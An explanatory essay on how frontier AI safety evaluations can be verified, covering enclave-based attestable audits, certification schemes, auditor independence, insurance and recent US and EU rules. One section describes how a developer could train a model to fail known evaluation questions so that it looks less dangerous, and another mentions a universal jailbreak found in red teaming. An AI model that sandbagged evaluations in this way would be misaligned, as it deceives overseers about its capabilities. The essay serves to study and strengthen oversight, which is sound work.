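A **trusted execution environment**, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that can attest which code it ran. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change what happens inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to test a model when the developer will not share its weights and the evaluator will not share its questions.

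Their protocol has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too big for the enclave, the developer can have an enclave make a compressed version. The enclave signs a statement linking the two versions.
2. **Audit.** The developer and the evaluator each check that the enclave is running the agreed software. The developer sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions and scoring program. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links hashes of the model and the test to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
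3. **Use.** A customer sends a prompt to an enclave holding the model. The enclave stops if the weights do not match the hash in the audit, and otherwise returns a reply with a signed link to the audit result.

This would keep an evaluator's questions hidden from the developer. It could also prevent simple mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared the enclave with an ordinary processor and with a GPU.

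| | Enclave | Processor without an enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from working without a GPU, since adding the enclave only about doubled the total. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished system using GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

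The accuracy results suggest that compressing a model can lower its test score. The enclave had limited memory, so the researchers rounded the model's weights to 4 bits, while the GPU ran a more precise version. The enclave's score rises to 57.4% if unreadable answers are excluded, so the compressed model may have lost points partly because of how it formatted its answers. In a test of dangerous capabilities, either reduced ability or formatting errors would make the compressed model look safer than the full version.

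Frontier models are also far larger than the prototype's model and need many GPUs working together. When Schnabl and colleagues wrote their paper, enclaves could not yet span several GPUs.

Readers have to trust the company that makes the hardware, because every signature depends on that company's secret key. In the prototype, that company is Amazon, which is also a major investor in Anthropic. A test can run on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can rely on whichever maker they trust. But each additional maker increases the risk of a leak, because one broken enclave would be enough to expose the model's weights or the test questions.

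Researchers have broken into enclaves, for example by measuring side effects of a calculation or by giving the chip false information about where data sits in memory. According to noze, the attestation on Nvidia's H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. The developer, or a cloud company working for it, usually has the machine in its own building and therefore has the physical access such attacks require.

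To protect the developer's secrets, the enclave in *Attestable Audits* releases only one overall result. Evaluators therefore cannot read the transcripts for signs that the model cheated or that the grader made mistakes. METR and AISI found many of the problems in their own tests by reading transcripts.

### When the developer sees the questions first

Luck and colleagues show that, in a common type of certification scheme, a certificate can be worthless even if every proof behind it is valid. In these schemes, the auditor sends the test data to the provider, the provider then commits to a model, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that this model passes. Later proofs show customers that they are getting the certified model.

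The weakness is that the provider sees the test before it commits. It can construct training data that makes a model pass this test but behave quite differently elsewhere, then follow the rest of the protocol honestly. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and less than 30% on new data of the same kind.

Luck and colleagues ran standard statistical tests for differences between the training data and the audit data, and the tests did not expose the attacks. The attacks also worked on certificates of fairness and of privacy.

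Luck and colleagues then examined nine recent schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three were open to attack outright. The papers describing the other three did not give enough detail to be sure, but they proposed using public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable. The cryptography was not broken in any of these cases. The schemes proved what they were designed to prove, which was how a model performed on one fixed dataset.

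The remedy is to make the test data independent of both the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues prove that, under their version of the protocol, a model that passes also has the certified property on fresh data, within a small margin of error. The provider has to commit before the auditor draws the questions, and the auditor has to draw new ones for every audit. Reusing old questions is unsafe if the provider learned many of them during the last audit.

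The experiments tested accuracy, fairness and privacy, not dangerous capabilities. A developer that wanted to claim its model lacked a dangerous capability could attack in the opposite direction, by training the model to fail the questions it expected the evaluator to use. Suppose a model can solve 60% of an evaluator's 2,000 questions, but the developer has seen 200 of them and trained the model to get those wrong. If the audit uses those 200, the model scores 0%. If the evaluator draws 200 at random after the commitment, only about 20 will be ones the developer has seen, and the model will score about 54%. Random drawing would not help if the developer had seen all 2,000.

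Luck and colleagues assume a provider that sets out to deceive, but they present no evidence that a frontier developer has done this. Accidental contamination also makes test data dependent on the model, so the rule about fresh questions is useful even when everyone is honest.

### A valid proof of a bad test

Cryptographic commitments and secure hardware can prove that a particular model produced a set of answers, or that a particular program gave those answers a certain score, but not that the test was good. If Epoch AI had run the original FrontierMath inside a secure enclave, the hardware would still have signed the scores despite the faulty answer key.

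A proof also covers only the runs that the developer presents. It can confirm that a model failed a task, but not whether the model would have succeeded with a larger budget or had already succeeded in a private run.

Much of the evidence behind a safety case does not come from computation. In Anthropic's case for its CB-2 verdict, cryptography could help most with the RNA and virus-shell tasks, where a program can score the model's answers. It could also show which model snapshot the biologists used and prevent later changes to their ratings, but it could not show that the ratings were right.

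## Who should choose and pay the evaluator, and what do laws require?

Somebody still has to judge whether the biologists' ratings were right, and whoever chooses and pays that person can influence the judgment. There are four main ways to choose and pay the evaluator.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires an auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer |
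| The government licenses private verifiers | Usually the developer, from the licensed firms | Usually the developer | The developer, unless the law makes release depend on a certificate |
| An insurer assesses the risk | The insurer, though the developer may pick the insurer | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer, if the law forbids release without cover |
| A government institute runs the tests | The government | Taxpayers | The developer, unless the law gives the government a veto |

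### Hiring an auditor

The first arrangement is the quickest to set up, because companies already hire auditors to check their accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies also routinely show sensitive information to potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

Its weakness, as in Gujarat, is that an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Miles Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* goes further by proposing a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, which resembles the Gujarat reform. Its managers would need protection from the companies, particularly if the companies supplied most of the money.

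### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's independence matters less if the auditor sees very little. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
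| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, with a wider view of risks across the company | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Only the highest level rules out serious deception. A clean report at either level auditors can reach today therefore still depends on the assumption that the company did not try to deceive them. That assumption may be reasonable, but the report should state it.

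Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire once their assumptions are no longer true. A yearly audit can go out of date quickly. For example, an auditor who approved OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards in July 2026 would have done so two months before Astra reached the Critical level.

To stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, the proposal includes standard terms of engagement, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for an oversight body, modelled on the one for financial auditors in the United States, that could revoke auditors' accreditation. Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the 48 authors, and their organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

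### AVERI's pilot with Google

Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote this kind of auditing. AVERI's funders include Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

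In August, AVERI reported on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the weights. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how it worked:

1. AVERI took unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety test whose owner, MLCommons, keeps some questions in reserve.
2. Google and AVERI each approved the code that would run. Google could hide parts of its own code, provided that the hidden parts called only approved functions that could not send the prompts out over the network.
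3. The encrypted prompts and weights went into a secure enclave on Google's cloud, which ran the model.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

The pilot's technical report puts the extra computing at under 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements of its own chip. The extra computing was far greater in *Attestable Audits*, whose enclave had no GPU. Most of the pilot's cost came from legal agreements and code review. These costs might fall if companies reused the same contracts and software.

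The test still required trusting Google, because the team could not inspect or restrict all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and checked the statement about what the enclave had run. The model was also small enough to fit on a single GPU and had been on general sale for about a year, so the test could not have affected its launch.

The pilot showed that an auditor can keep its questions secret from a developer. AVERI and Google published the method but no safety score, so the public learned nothing about how safe the model was. AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

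### Would developers shop for a lenient verifier?

Some policymakers want governments to license private bodies, called **independent verification organisations** (IVOs), to check whether developers meet safety goals set by the state. Gillian Hadfield developed an early version of the idea, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned another version into model legislation. Supporters of IVOs argue that private experts understand the technology better than a government agency can, and that competition between IVOs will keep their methods up to date.

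In AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Verifiers known for strictness could then lose customers to lenient ones, and competition that is supposed to improve methods would instead lower standards.

Shopping for a verifier could do harm even if every verifier were honest. Suppose a developer can quietly approach up to five verifiers and hire the first to approve its model. If the verifiers err independently, the certificate is no stronger evidence than the best-of-five test report in the earlier example. A public record of every approach would let readers see how many verifiers had refused to approve the model.

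Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It leaves open whether there should be one verifier or many, but concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. A single verifier would stop developers from shopping around for a verifier, but it would also end the competition that made private verification attractive. Assigning developers to licensed verifiers at random would keep several firms in business without letting developers choose among them.

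Supporters also disagree with some of the legislation on what a verifier should check. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a member of Fathom, compares verification to a crash test of the product, not an audit of whether a laboratory kept its word. But the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would have verifiers audit how the largest developers manage risk and report to federal overseers, according to the Institute for Law and AI. A company can follow its risk management procedures and still release a dangerous model if those procedures are inadequate.

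Connecticut has gone furthest, with a new AI law that creates a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. A verifier's certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. California's SB 813, which would have shielded developers from liability, failed this session.

### Would an insurer be stricter?

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the resulting losses, whereas a verifier that makes the same mistake may lose only its reputation. This gives the insurer a reason to inspect the developer properly and charge more for a dangerous model. If the law forbade releasing a model without insurance, an insurer could also stop a release by refusing to insure it.

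Insurers have not yet shown that they can do this. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how those customers govern them, or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' defences. Most of this evidence concerns companies that use AI rather than develop it. An insurer covering only a handful of frontier developers could more easily demand access as a condition of the policy, but it would need the same experts as any other evaluator.

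Many insurers are also trying to avoid covering AI risks. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that standard forms for excluding AI from policies became available in January 2026. Google has arranged cover for some of its cloud customers through Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but such deals are still unusual.

The largest risks are the hardest to insure, because policies cap what they pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and its developer's policy pays at most $1 billion. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year would halve that chance.

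```
Yearly saving for the insurer:  0.5% x $1 billion   = $5 million
Yearly saving for everyone:     0.5% x $50 billion  = $250 million
```

The safeguard would benefit society by much more than it costs, but it would save the insurer only a tenth of its cost, so the insurer has little reason to insist on it. Raising the limit would help until it exceeded what insurers could pay. Catastrophes are also rare, so a careless insurer could collect premiums for years before anyone discovered its mistake. Insurance therefore looks more promising for frequent, moderate losses than for the disasters that frontier developers test for.

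### What the laws require

Most current rules make developers disclose what they did. Fewer require an outsider to test a model or to judge the company's conduct.

| Rule | From when | Disclosure | Outside testing | Outside judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028 | Yes | No | Yes, on whether the company complied |
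| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign | Yes, mainly to the EU's AI Office | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| White House Accord | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | Only a plan for safety controls | No | Yes, on the company's controls, but voluntary |

The main duties in the three state laws apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these companies to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also state how much outside evaluators were involved, so a company that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier version would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

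The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same disclosure rules. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Lawmakers had dropped a proposed audit requirement from this bill too, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

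Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the law's biggest departure from those of California and New York.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor every year. The developer cannot make the payment depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But the Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm such as Accenture could audit a developer it also works with. The Act also does not limit how many years a developer may keep the same auditor, though even the old rules in Gujarat did.

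The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. It must assess the developer's internal controls, describe any significant failure to comply, and disclose its own conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act also requires the developer to give state officials a copy, which may also be redacted.

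The auditor mainly checks whether the developer published what the law requires and followed its own framework, rather than whether its models are safe. A developer with a weak framework could pass every year, and the auditor has no power to stop a release. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company the audit rule covers. Each later violation carries a fine of up to $3 million.

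The Act also protects employees responsible for safety if they report a serious danger to state or federal officials or to certain colleagues, but its list of recipients does not include the auditor. After OpenAI dismissed researchers over alleged disclosures to METR, employees might reasonably want written protection for reporting to an auditor.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside tests. Companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, and must give them adequate access, information and time. There are two main exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also go without them if it searched early and found no one qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.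 In either case, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show that it complies with the EU's AI Act in some other way.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord's text, turning these steps into law may make sense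 later.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for its safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to audit against, which could be useful if the companies let them criticise the drafts. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

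### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

A government institute has no model to sell and does not need a developer's fee, so it is the most independent of the four kinds of assessor. Events in April 2026 showed that this independence can matter little if the institute has no authority.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI tested the model and its safeguards. It found that the model was the most capable yet on individual hacking tasks, and it found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert red teaming. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own external red teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. It also reports that AISI was unable to test that version properly, and that OpenAI released the model to the public.

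OpenAI acted on the unwelcome result, so AISI's work probably made the product safer. But without the second result, OpenAI relied on evidence from testers it had engaged itself. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He also acknowledged that the new safeguards may have worked, and that OpenAI had other defences, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious users.

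None of the rules in the table would clearly have changed the outcome. California's law requires OpenAI to disclose how far outsiders were involved. An Illinois auditor could later ask whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, but would have no grounds to object if the framework did not require a retest. The EU Code's requirement of adequate time is more relevant, but it still leaves the decision to the company.

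A law could require a developer to wait before releasing a model until the institute that found a serious flaw has tested the repair. The law would need to set a deadline for the test, perhaps ten working days, so that an understaffed institute could not delay a product indefinitely. If the deadline passed without a result, an official outside the company could decide whether to allow a limited release.

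Giving a government that power is also risky, because politicians control an institute's budget and leadership. That same month, the US Commerce Department reportedly dropped Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as its choice to lead the American government's testing centre while he was already joining. A government might also press for a release for military or economic reasons. Publishing the institute's findings before the decision, with only hazardous details removed, would make them harder for either the company or the government to ignore.
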